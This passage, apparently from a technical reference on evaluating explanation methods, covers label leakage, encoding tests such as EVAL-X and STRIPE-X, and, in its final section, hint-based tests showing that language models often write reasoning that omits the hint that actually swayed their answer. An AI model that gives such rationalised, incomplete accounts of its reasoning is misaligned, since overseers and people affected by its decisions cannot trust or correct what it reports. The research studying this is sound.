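1. The tester trains the surrogate to predict the label from inputs with randomly chosen features masked. The mask is a value that never occurs in the data.
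2. The tester runs the explainer on new inputs and ranks each input's features by score.
3. The surrogate receives only the top n% of each input's features, and the tester averages the log of the probability it gives to the true label.
4. Repeating this for values of n from 0 to 100 produces the inclusion curve.
5. The tester draws a horizontal line at the surrogate's result for the full input and looks for points above it.

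The masks have to be random. A surrogate trained on the explainer's own selections could learn to read the answer from the pattern of gaps. The area under the curve (iAUC) summarises the result:

iAUC = E[ log p_surr(y | top n% of features) ]

Here p_surr is the surrogate's probability, y is the true label, and E is the average over inputs and all values of n. A higher iAUC (closer to zero) is better.

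Points above the line can reveal leakage of the true label. For explanations of the predicted label, Lemma 2 keeps the curve at or below the line if the surrogate is accurate, so the curve can look normal while individual explanations exaggerate. A tester can check those directly by computing, for each input,

excess = p_surr(ŷ | features shown) − p_surr(ŷ | all features)

where ŷ is the predicted class. In the log-odds example the excess is 31 percentage points. Some positive values are unavoidable, but their average is informative. If an explainer showed the same features for every input, the average excess could not be positive, because extra information raises the probability of the likeliest class on average. A positive average therefore means that the choice of features favours the predicted class. In the example from Lemma 3, the displayed features imply an average of 74%, against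 a true average of 70%. This check needs no labels once the surrogate exists, so it also works on the one explanation that a patient receives.

### Ten methods on three clinical datasets

Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent methods with three that they call distribution-aware. The distribution-aware methods each produce one list for all classes and favour features that keep the class probabilities close to those from the full input. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had introduced one of them, REAL-X, along with the EVAL-X test for encoding. The other two, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, were new.

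The tasks were to detect a heart-conduction fault in 10-second electrocardiograms (ECGs), grade diabetic eye disease in retinal images, and predict readmission within 30 days from discharge notes. Many of the class-dependent methods rose above the full-input line on all three datasets when they explained the true label, but the iAUC scores were mixed when they explained the predicted label. The table shows seven of the ten methods.

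| Method | Type | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| LIME | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Integrated Gradients | Class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
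| Grad-CAM | Class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |

REAL-X had the best score on ECGs, but its lead of 0.001 over Grad-CAM was far smaller than the margin of error. On retinal images, FastSHAP-KL was clearly the best and REAL-X came second to last. LIME and SHAP-S tied for first on discharge notes, where the scores of all eight methods tested were within 0.021 of each other.

The most informative comparison is between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, because both compute Shapley values with the same surrogate and differ only in what they explain. SHAP-KL was clearly better on ECGs, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped on retinal images and discharge notes. On the small CIFAR-10 images, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461. Distribution-aware explanations therefore help on some tasks, but the clinical results alone would not justify abandoning class-dependent methods.

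### When estimation error looks like leakage

A curve can also rise above the line because the surrogate is inaccurate. Suppose a label is correct 70% of the time, and the surrogate assigns it a probability of 70% when given half of the features but an overconfident 95% when given all of them. Its average log probability is −0.61 for half of the features and −0.93 for the full input. The partial input therefore appears to predict better, although nothing has leaked.

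Jethani and colleagues use the distribution-aware methods as a control. By Lemma 2, those methods cannot truly beat the full input, so any rise above the line must come from error. FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on discharge notes. The class-dependent methods rose further when they explained the true label, which suggests that leakage caused most of their excess. This is good evidence, but it does not fully separate leakage from error, because each method selects different features and the surrogate may be less accurate on some selections than others.

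The researchers also compared the surrogate with the original model on full inputs. Their AUROC scores were almost the same: 0.997 for both on ECGs, 0.951 against 0.947 on retinal images, and 0.774 against 0.775 on discharge notes. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so the overconfident surrogate above could match the original's AUROC exactly and still put the line in the wrong place. A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with how often each label occurs, would be more relevant.

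In the full retinal dataset, 73.5% of the images were normal, but the test set had equal numbers of each of the five grades. A surrogate that has learned a distribution in which most images are normal will do badly on this test set whatever the explainer selects. Giving every grade a probability of 20% would score −1.61, better than five of the ten methods. Lemma 2 also assumes that the test cases follow the distribution the surrogate has learned, so this mismatch may have contributed to FastSHAP-KL's rise above the line.

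Averages can also hide differences between classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that tests which replace important values work well for some classes and barely at all for others. They suspect that a classifier may associate the replacement value, such as zero, with one class, so inserting it strengthens the prediction of that class. They propose subtracting a penalty for the gap between classes from the mean score. If the test score is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the mean is 0.5, the penalty is half the gap, also 0.5, and the adjusted score is 0. A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al., 2025), used synthetic data with known relevant features to examine whether such gaps come from the attributions or from the test.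 For inclusion curves, the simplest precaution is to draw a separate curve for each class.

### How SHAP-KL works

Ordinary SHAP values a set of features by the output for one class. SHAP-KL values it by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the classes:

v(S) = −Σ p(y | x) · ln[ p(y | x) / p(y | x_S) ]

The sum runs over the classes. Here p(y | x) is the surrogate's probability of class y given the full input, and p(y | x_S) is its probability given only the features in S. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. SHAP-KL uses v(S) in the usual Shapley formula.

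Jethani and colleagues chose this measure because they could prove that, without access to the true labels, the explainer with the highest possible iAUC minimises the same divergence over its top-ranked features. SHAP-KL approximates that explainer, because the Shapley formula averages over all sets of features, not just the top-ranked ones. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce the scores in one step. For 2,500 retinal images, SHAP-KL took 6,348 minutes, while FastSHAP-KL took about half a minute after 2,918 minutes of training.

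The approximation fails on the log-odds example. SHAP-KL gives the three features scores of 0.014, 0.008 and −0.021, so its top two are again x1 and x2, and showing them still implies 83% for A. Adding x3 first makes the probabilities much worse, which lowers its Shapley average and puts it last, even though a reader who has been shown x1 and x2 needs x3 as well.

No other ranking would solve this completely. Feature x2 alone comes closest to the true 52.5% of any single feature, at 65%, but the closest pair is x1 and x3, at 38%. Because the best pair does not include the best single feature, no ranking can produce both. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge this general limit and warn against describing the top-scoring features as the most predictive ones. For an input with such evenly balanced evidence, an explanation should show all three features.

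A positive SHAP-KL score means that a feature brings the probabilities closer to those from the full input. It does not show which class the feature supports, which people often want to know. For example, a patient could not learn from it whether a reading raised or lowered a predicted risk.

### Showing the evidence on both sides

Jethani and colleagues themselves defend class-dependent explanations for questions about a fixed class. For example, a chemist with a model that predicts whether a molecule stops a bacterium from growing may want to know which parts of the molecule raise the predicted probability that it does. The chemist asks about the same class for every molecule, so the choice of class carries no information about any of them. How best to evaluate such explanations is still an open question.

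For other uses, they advise people to read the explanations for every class, but concede that combining them may be an unrealistic burden. With two classes, a single signed list is enough as long as the display includes the negative scores. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) extends this to more classes by attributing the difference between two class scores, z_a − z_b. A positive score favours class a and a negative one favours class b. The user still has to choose which two classes to compare, and the five retinal grades would allow ten pairs.

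Some explainers lose opposing evidence before anyone selects features for the explanation. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that predicts heart attacks as max(0, 0.9x1 − x2), where x1 is chest pain and x2 is pain that worsens with breathing. When both are present, the output is 0, and gradient-based methods give both features a score of 0. The paper's method, CAFE, reports positive and negative influence separately and returns 0.9 and −0.9. Shapley values with a zero baseline would also show the conflict, at 0.45 and −0.45. In the networks the paper examined, gradient-based methods neglected conflicts in an average of 49% of neurons.

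Other researchers have instead made explanations more specific to one class. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that explaining one class's score in isolation produces heatmaps that highlight irrelevant areas. They compare heatmaps across classes, and report improvements of up to twofold for 18 attribution methods on 7 kinds of network. In the paper's first version, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), they convert each pixel's scores for the different classes into shares that add up to 1, and delete the pixel from a class's map unless that class's share is above chance. On grids of four photographs, this raised the proportion of Guided Backpropagation's heatmap that fell on the correct photograph from 0.35 to 0.89.

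That helps identify which object belongs to which class, but it does not address leakage and may worsen it. In the log-odds example, the same procedure with signed scores would keep x1 and x2 in the map for A and delete x3, the main reason to doubt A. A heatmap can therefore do well on a localisation test and still overstate the class it explains.

### Effects on users' confidence

Jethani and colleagues left for later work the question of how miscalibrated explanations affect people's decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was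 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate, as one would expect from leakage. But the study combined occlusion heatmaps with explanations written by a language model, and did not measure whether either overstated the AI's answer.

Repeating a task might also raise confidence. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a similar three-stage study of clinicians. When explanations appeared, the clinicians' confidence increased, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident in some cases and less in others. The rest may have felt surer because they were doing the task for the third time. In Cohen and colleagues' study, confidence did not rise between the first two stages, so repetition is a less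 likely cause there.

Heatmaps showed little benefit in at least one careful clinical study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how an AI's prediction raised 35 neurosurgeons' diagnostic accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%. Of the changes they made to their decisions because of the explanations, 31% were for the worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when neutral explanations accompanied them, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

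Explanations can help when people can check the argument. Cohen and colleagues also tested law-school admission questions, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right and corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. Those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right and corrected 47.5% of the mistakes. A logic question contains all the information needed to test an explanation, whereas a list of favourable features leaves some of it out.

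Evaluative AI, a proposed alternative, presents evidence for and against a prediction and leaves the conclusion to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that this takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Some will make the effort if the evidence is easy to access. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study with 208 participants, 64% opened both source documents for every claim. Some reported spotting errors in the AI's logic when its explanation did not match the evidence. A clinician can catch the missing "denies" this way, but only if the display links to the full discharge note.

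## Testing whether the choice of features gives the answer away

An explainer for film reviews could highlight a full stop whenever the answer is "positive" and a comma whenever it is "negative". Nearly every review contains both marks, so neither is evidence about the film, but anyone who notices the pattern can tell the answer from the highlight. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* uses this example to illustrate encoding, in which an explanation conveys the answer through its choice of features rather than their values. In label leakage, by contrast, the displayed features are real evidence, but one-sided.

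A deletion test on the original model would expose the punctuation marks, because removing a full stop hardly changes the output. Encoding can go unnoticed when a tester trains a second model to predict the answer from the highlights, since that model can learn the pattern too. (Calculations in this section that are not credited to a source are this reference's own.)

### How two networks come to share a code

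Some explainers consist of two networks. A selector sees the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor has to give the answer from those features alone. INVASE, a well-known example, trains both together to maximise

E[ log p(y | selected features) − λ · (number of selected features) ]

Here y is the answer, either a true label or the output of a trained model, and λ is the penalty for each selected feature. L2X, another such explainer, sets a fixed limit on the number of features instead.

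*Have We Learned to Explain?* reports that L2X's predictor identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when the selector could choose only one of each picture's 784 pixels. A model given the whole picture reached 97.8%. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had already recognised the digit, and the position of the pixel it chose conveyed that digit to the predictor.

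The paper proves that this training rewards such a code. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can assign a different pixel to each digit, and the predictor only has to look up which pixel it received. The code predicts perfectly from a single feature, so it scores better than any explanation that needs two or more. With up to two pixels, there are 307,721 possible selections, enough to convey degrees of confidence as well, which is how the paper extends the proof to uncertain labels.

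The code can develop during training without anyone designing it. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) show a negative beer review for which the selector picked only a dash, while people had marked a phrase about stale cereal grains. They chose the example for effect, but their explanation applies generally. Early in training, the selector may happen to pick the dash more often in negative reviews. The predictor then learns to associate the dash with "negative", which rewards the selector for picking it in those reviews even more often.

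The dash need not be related to the label in the data. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a dash, its presence leaves the chance of a negative review at 50%. But if the selector picks the dash only in negative reviews, that chance rises to 100% when the dash is selected. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) also warns that joint training can create spurious correlations in a clean dataset.

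Liu and colleagues add a third network, which they train on full reviews and then freeze. The selected text must also lead this network to the right label, so training no longer rewards a private code between the other two networks. This increased the overlap between the selected text and human-marked passages by up to 8.6%, although that overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Leaving out the feature that decides

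A selector can also pick relevant features but leave out the most important one. *Have We Learned to Explain?* describes a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. The next thing to look at is heart imaging if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and perhaps a chest X-ray if it is normal. The selector can show the predictor only the heart scan or only the X-ray, because its choice reveals the troponin result. Showing troponin too would use another feature without giving the predictor new information.

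The paper proves this for any rule that works as a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. Features that only decide which branch applies, called control flow features, are left out of the best-scoring explanation. On three artificial datasets where one such feature mattered in every case, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. A doctor who saw these explanations would often not learn why one scan mattered and the other didn't.

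### Scoring the highlights with a separate evaluator

The paper's test, EVAL-X, prevents the model that scores the highlights from learning the code. The tester first trains this model, the evaluator, in the same way as the surrogate for inclusion curves, hiding each feature with a probability of one half. The tester then gives the evaluator only the features that the explainer selected for new inputs and records how well it predicts the label. On the single pixels from L2X, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

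EVAL-X uses one model to handle every possible set of features, which could make it inaccurate. To check this, the researchers trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of 11 features. EVAL-X gave AUROC scores at most 0.027 lower than these models did, and both approaches ranked the same explainer first on all three datasets.

That explainer was REAL-X, which the paper introduces. It trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector to find a few features from which this predictor can give the right answer. The predictor is never trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn to read the answer from which features were selected. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. In the artificial datasets, it selected the control flow feature every time.

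These results partly reflect REAL-X's training objective, which is almost exactly what EVAL-X measures. Two radiologists also ranked the explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of 4. The ranking is evidence that REAL-X's selections are useful to experts, but not that they describe what a model did.

### A control built from the label alone

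An explanation can do well on EVAL-X without any information about how the model reached its answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative film reviews in the training data. For a new review, it takes the model's predicted label and highlights the words that are most typical of that label compared with the other. It does not consult the model again. The model's accuracy on full reviews was 92.5%, and the highlights scored almost as well:

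| Words highlighted | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The paper counts a drop of more than ten points from the model's accuracy as a sign of encoding, so highlights of ten or more words pass. The ten-word result is only just above the cutoff and varied by about five points between evaluators, but the 50- and 100-word results clearly pass.

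These highlights are harder to recognise as a problem than punctuation marks, because a word such as "dreadful" really is evidence of a bad review. EVAL-X gives them a high score for that reason, even though they are clear rationalisations. The explanation method starts from the answer and selects words that support it, without checking whether the model used any of them.

Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by trying single words until the evaluator returns the predicted label, so one highlighted word is enough to match the model's accuracy. Without that access, the researchers trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes, which gave 83% with 50 words and 91% with 100.

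A tester can use the label-only explanation as a control, provided it highlights as many words as the real explainer and explains the same predictions. With ten words, this control scores 83.7% on EVAL-X. An explainer that scored 85% would beat it by less than the variation between evaluators, so the score would be no evidence that the explainer reflects the model, even though it would look good next to the model's accuracy of 92.5%. Random highlights are a much weaker control, because most words in a review have little to do with its verdict.

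The label-only control is most useful in tests that run the original model. Suppose two classifiers both call a review positive, one because of "brilliant" and the other because of "superb". The control highlights the same word for both. If it highlights "brilliant", deleting that word lowers the first classifier's score but not the second's. A faithful explainer would highlight a different word for each classifier and so beat the control on average.

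### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the fault through conditional dependence. An explanation consists of a set v of selected features and their values a. Let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

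P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right-hand side is the probability of the label y for someone who sees only the values. The left-hand side is the probability for someone who also knows that the explainer chose to show those values. If the two probabilities differ, the choice itself carries information about the label.

In one example, three features, x1, x2 and x3, are independent coin flips. The label has a 90% chance of equalling x1 if x3 = 1, and a 90% chance of equalling x2 if x3 = 0. The explainer shows x1 when x3 is 1 and x2 when x3 is 0, so it never shows x3.

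Suppose the explainer shows x1 = 1. Across all inputs with x1 = 1, the label is 1 in 90% of the cases with x3 = 1 and in 50% of the others, an average of 70%. But the explainer shows x1 only when x3 = 1, so the true probability here is 90%. The difference comes from x3, which the explainer hides.

An explainer that showed x3 together with x1 or x2 would not encode, because the displayed value of x3 would already account for the choice. An explainer that always shows the same features cannot encode either, but it can still be uninformative. For example, always showing x3 leaves the label's probability at 50%. The definition also allows an explainer to choose features at random, since a random choice carries no information about the label.

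### Why existing tests can favour encoding

ROAR retrains the model without the selected features and gives an explanation a better score the more accuracy falls. In the coin-flip example, the explainer selects x1 whenever x3 = 1, so ROAR removes x1. In those cases x2 is unrelated to the label, and x3 can't predict the label without x1. Accuracy falls to 50%, so the explanation gets the best possible score even though it leaves out x3, the deciding feature.

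ROAR can also penalise a good explanation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that detects whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explainer marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. A model retrained on these pictures can then find the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy does not fall.

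One way to measure how much information the blank areas carry is to train a classifier on their shapes alone. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, such a classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. This makes ROAR's results hard to interpret, but it does not by itself prove that the explanations encode the answer, since a faithful heatmap may trace the outline of an object.

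An alternative, ROAD, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to recognise, and does not retrain the model. With a fixed filling colour and no retraining, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explainers (a correlation of 0.01). With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.58. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAD scores still seem to change when the heatmaps are processed without using any information about the model, so the fix is only partial.

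Puli and colleagues describe the FRESH test as a version of ROAR that deletes the selected features instead of masking them. But *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which introduced FRESH, describes training a separate network to predict from the selected text alone. The criticism applies to both versions. In the coin-flip example, a network given only the selected feature could repeat its value and be right 90% of the time, as often as a model with all three features. It could also learn the punctuation code. FRESH guarantees that the final prediction used only the selected text, but not that the text reveals why the explainer selected it.

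EVAL-X does better, because an explanation with the highest possible score never encodes, as Puli and colleagues prove. That guarantee is of limited use when explanations have to be short, because they may not be able to reach that score. The table compares four explainers on the coin-flip example. The first results column shows the average log probability that ROAR's new model gives to the true label, where lower is better. In the other two score columns, higher is better. The last two columns refer to STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' own test.

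| Features shown | ROAR | EVAL-X | Encoding penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, with x1 or x2 as x3 dictates | −0.69 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| x1 or x2 as x3 dictates, without x3 | −0.69 | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always x1 | −0.51 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always x3 | −0.51 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

When explanations are limited to one feature, the encoding explanation has the best EVAL-X score. REAL-X optimises the same score, so it has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it selected the encoding explanation for at least 80% of inputs in a simulation. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, where a colour determined which of two animals mattered, it left out the colour every time. REAL-X always included the control flow feature in the earlier experiments, but there it could select as many features as it needed, with a penalty for selecting more.

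### Adding a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

The penalty φ is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the displayed values. It measures how much the explainer's choice reveals about the label beyond what the values do. To estimate φ, the tester trains a classifier to predict from the displayed values whether the explainer would have selected those features. The classifier makes each prediction once with the label and once without it. If the label makes no difference to the predictions, φ is zero.

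An explanation that does not encode cannot score below the score from guessing by class frequency, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, as in the table. In the cat and dog test, the encoding explanation without the colour scored −0.87, and one that conveyed the answer purely by position scored −5.95. An explanation that always showed the same patch scored −0.61.

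Their theorem guarantees that for each encoding explanation, some α is large enough to score it below every non-encoding explanation, but it does not guarantee a single α that works for all of them. In the coin-flip example, any α above 2.5 is enough, but an explanation with the same EVAL-X score and a penalty of only 0.01 would need an α above 25. A large α also magnifies errors in the penalty. At α = 20, an error of 0.02 shifts the score by 0.4.

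In principle, STRIPE-X also penalises label-only highlights. If a review contains both "great" and "dreadful", a method that produces them shows "dreadful" only when the predicted label is negative, so the choice of word reveals more about the label than the word itself does. For this purpose, the tester has to use the model's predictions as the labels, because otherwise the test concerns the data and not the model.

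Some rationalisations do not encode the answer in the choice of features. For example, an explainer may always show a copy of a feature that the model does not use. Neither STRIPE-X nor AXE can detect this, so the tester still has to run the model on altered inputs.

### Selecting features without hidden information

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which the probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the selected features. Otherwise, the selection reveals something about the hidden features, even if that doesn't help to predict the label.

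In their example, the label is the sum of two coin flips, x1 and x2. The selector shows only x1 for the input (1, 1), only x2 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). On its own, x1 = 1 is consistent with a sum of 1 or 2. But the selector shows x1 only when both flips are 1, so anyone who sees x1 can infer that the sum is 2. Likewise, an empty explanation means the sum is 0.

Under their standard, if every combination of values can occur, a selector that shows one feature per input must choose that feature without regard to the input. For example, a selector that shows x1 when x1 = 1 and x2 otherwise reveals that x1 = 0 whenever it shows x2. Similarly, a list of the three features with the largest SHAP scores reveals that every hidden feature scored lower. Short explanations that adapt to the input will therefore usually carry some information in their choice of features, and the practical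 question is how much.

SUWR, their own method, meets the standard by selecting features in steps. It makes the first choice without seeing any values, bases each later choice only on the values already selected, and never undoes a choice. For the patients with chest pain, it could start with troponin for everyone and then select the heart scan or the X-ray, so the explanation would include the deciding test.

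In a problem with ten binary features, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best accuracy possible without hiding information in the choice of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all exceeded it, which proves that their selections did hide information. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. SUWR stayed within the limit, but it is a predictor with a built-in explanation, so it does not explain an existing model.

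Another approach, from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), uses an adversary. Arthur is a classifier that can also answer "don't know". Merlin shows him part of an input to lead him to the right class, and the adversary, Morgana, shows him part of an input to mislead him. If Merlin and Arthur used the punctuation code, Morgana could mislead Arthur by showing him the comma in a positive review, so training favours features that are harder to misuse.

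If Merlin nearly always succeeds and Morgana nearly always fails, the features Merlin shows must be informative, provided the features are not distributed too unevenly. Suppose ten positive reviews each contain a different rare word, and a single negative review contains all ten. Each word occurs once in each class, so it isn't evidence for either class. Merlin can still use the rare words to signal "positive", because Morgana can exploit them in only one review. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this framework, has to assume a limit on this unevenness.

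### Highlights chosen by a language model

Puli and colleagues also tested highlights from the language model Llama 3. They wrote short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either ended the review or contained an instruction to swap the adjectives, so it acted as a control flow feature. They asked Llama 3 to classify each review and select the important words, including every word it had based the selection on.

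The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. In more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. When a review described the day as "resplendent" and the film as "hollow", it selected "hollow". When the second sentence applied the adjectives the other way round, it selected "resplendent". The choice of adjective therefore depended on the second sentence, which the selection left out.

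The experiment covers one model, one artificial type of review and the five most common selections, so it does not show how often language models encode in ordinary use. Omitting the second sentence does little harm when the highlights appear within the full review, because the reader can still see it. The omission matters more when someone sees only the selected words, or when developers use them to train a smaller model, which could learn to ignore the sentence that determined the answer.

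## Testing explanations that language models write

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the question and answer are already in its context. The model can therefore make a good case for the answer even if that case played no part in reaching it. The explanation also contains no scores for a tester to add up in a completeness check or compare with a fall in the output.

Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode and then explains that the income is too low. Anyone who had read the application and knew the result could have written the same sentence. The model does have one advantage over an outside reader, because it can still draw on the internal values it computed while reading the application. Only a test can show whether its explanation makes use of them. (Examples and calculations in this section that are not credited to a source are this reference's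 own.)

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can be a rationalisation, although it is not strictly a post-hoc explanation because it comes before the output. A model may lean towards an answer as soon as it has read the question and then write steps that lead there. As *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out, reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily cause it.

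The same paper tests for this by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and having the model answer immediately. If a model writes five sentences but would already give its final answer when cut off after the first, the other four did not affect the answer.

This test shows how much the answer depended on the text, not whether the text is accurate. A model may settle on a diagnosis because of a blood test before it writes any reasoning, and then correctly write that the blood test decided it. Reasoning that does affect the answer may also leave out what shaped the reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that dependence and accuracy don't always go together. Unfaithful reasoning was more common on questions where the model had only a weak initial leaning, while the answer was the same with and without reasoning mostly where the leaning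 was strong.

Researchers often overlook the problem. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. They estimate that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, had central claims that depended on the written reasoning accurately describing what the model does.

### Adding a hint

The best-known test changes one input and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

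1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The tester picks a different option and adds a hint in its favour, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. The model answers again, and the tester keeps only the cases where it switches to the hinted option.
4. A person or another language model checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Barez and colleagues summarise the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet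 acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, although both models write long reasoning before they answer.

A model can switch its answer even when the hint had no effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence. Suppose a model chooses option C 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. Then 40% of its apparent switches to C would have happened anyway, and the explanation need not mention the hint for those. A tester can avoid these chance switches by always taking the model's most likely output, or can measure how often the answer changes when the same prompt is run twice.

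The test has two other limits. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise a subtle pattern, and shouldn't then be expected to report it. The second limit is that the test only works on models that the hint can sway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. As models improve, fewer of them follow a bad hint, so the test has fewer cases to examine, even if their explanations are no more faithful than before.

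### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but doesn't make the reasons it gives false. For example, one loan model might refuse applicants only if their income is low and their postcode is on a list, while another refuses everyone whose postcode is on the list. Both models explain a refusal by giving only the applicant's low income as the reason. A higher income would reverse the first model's decision, so its stated reason is true but incomplete, whereas the second model would still refuse the applicant, so its stated reason is false. Both explanations would fail a test that changes only the postcode, so the tester has to change the income as well to tell them apart.

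Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test. They then replaced the reasoning that failed with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. When the answer changed, the model had depended on what it wrote, although the text omitted the hint.

They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question x and a piece of reasoning c. With x_h for the question with the hint and c_h for the reasoning the model then writes, the two effects are

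direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning written with the hint raises it from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points, so most of the hint's influence goes through the written reasoning. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets.

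This shows that the reasoning affects the answer, but it does not rule out rationalisation. A one-sided argument for option C makes almost any reader more likely to choose C, including the model that wrote it. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer and still hide the fact that the professor's opinion determined which side it would argue.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument relies on repeated sampling. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For one model with the professor hint, that chance reached almost 90% at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the model often lacks the space to report the hint and does not systematically hide it. But if only 10% of a model's responses mentioned the hint, the chance of at least one mention among 16 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. An applicant who received a single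 explanation from that model would still have a 90% chance of getting one that leaves out the hint.

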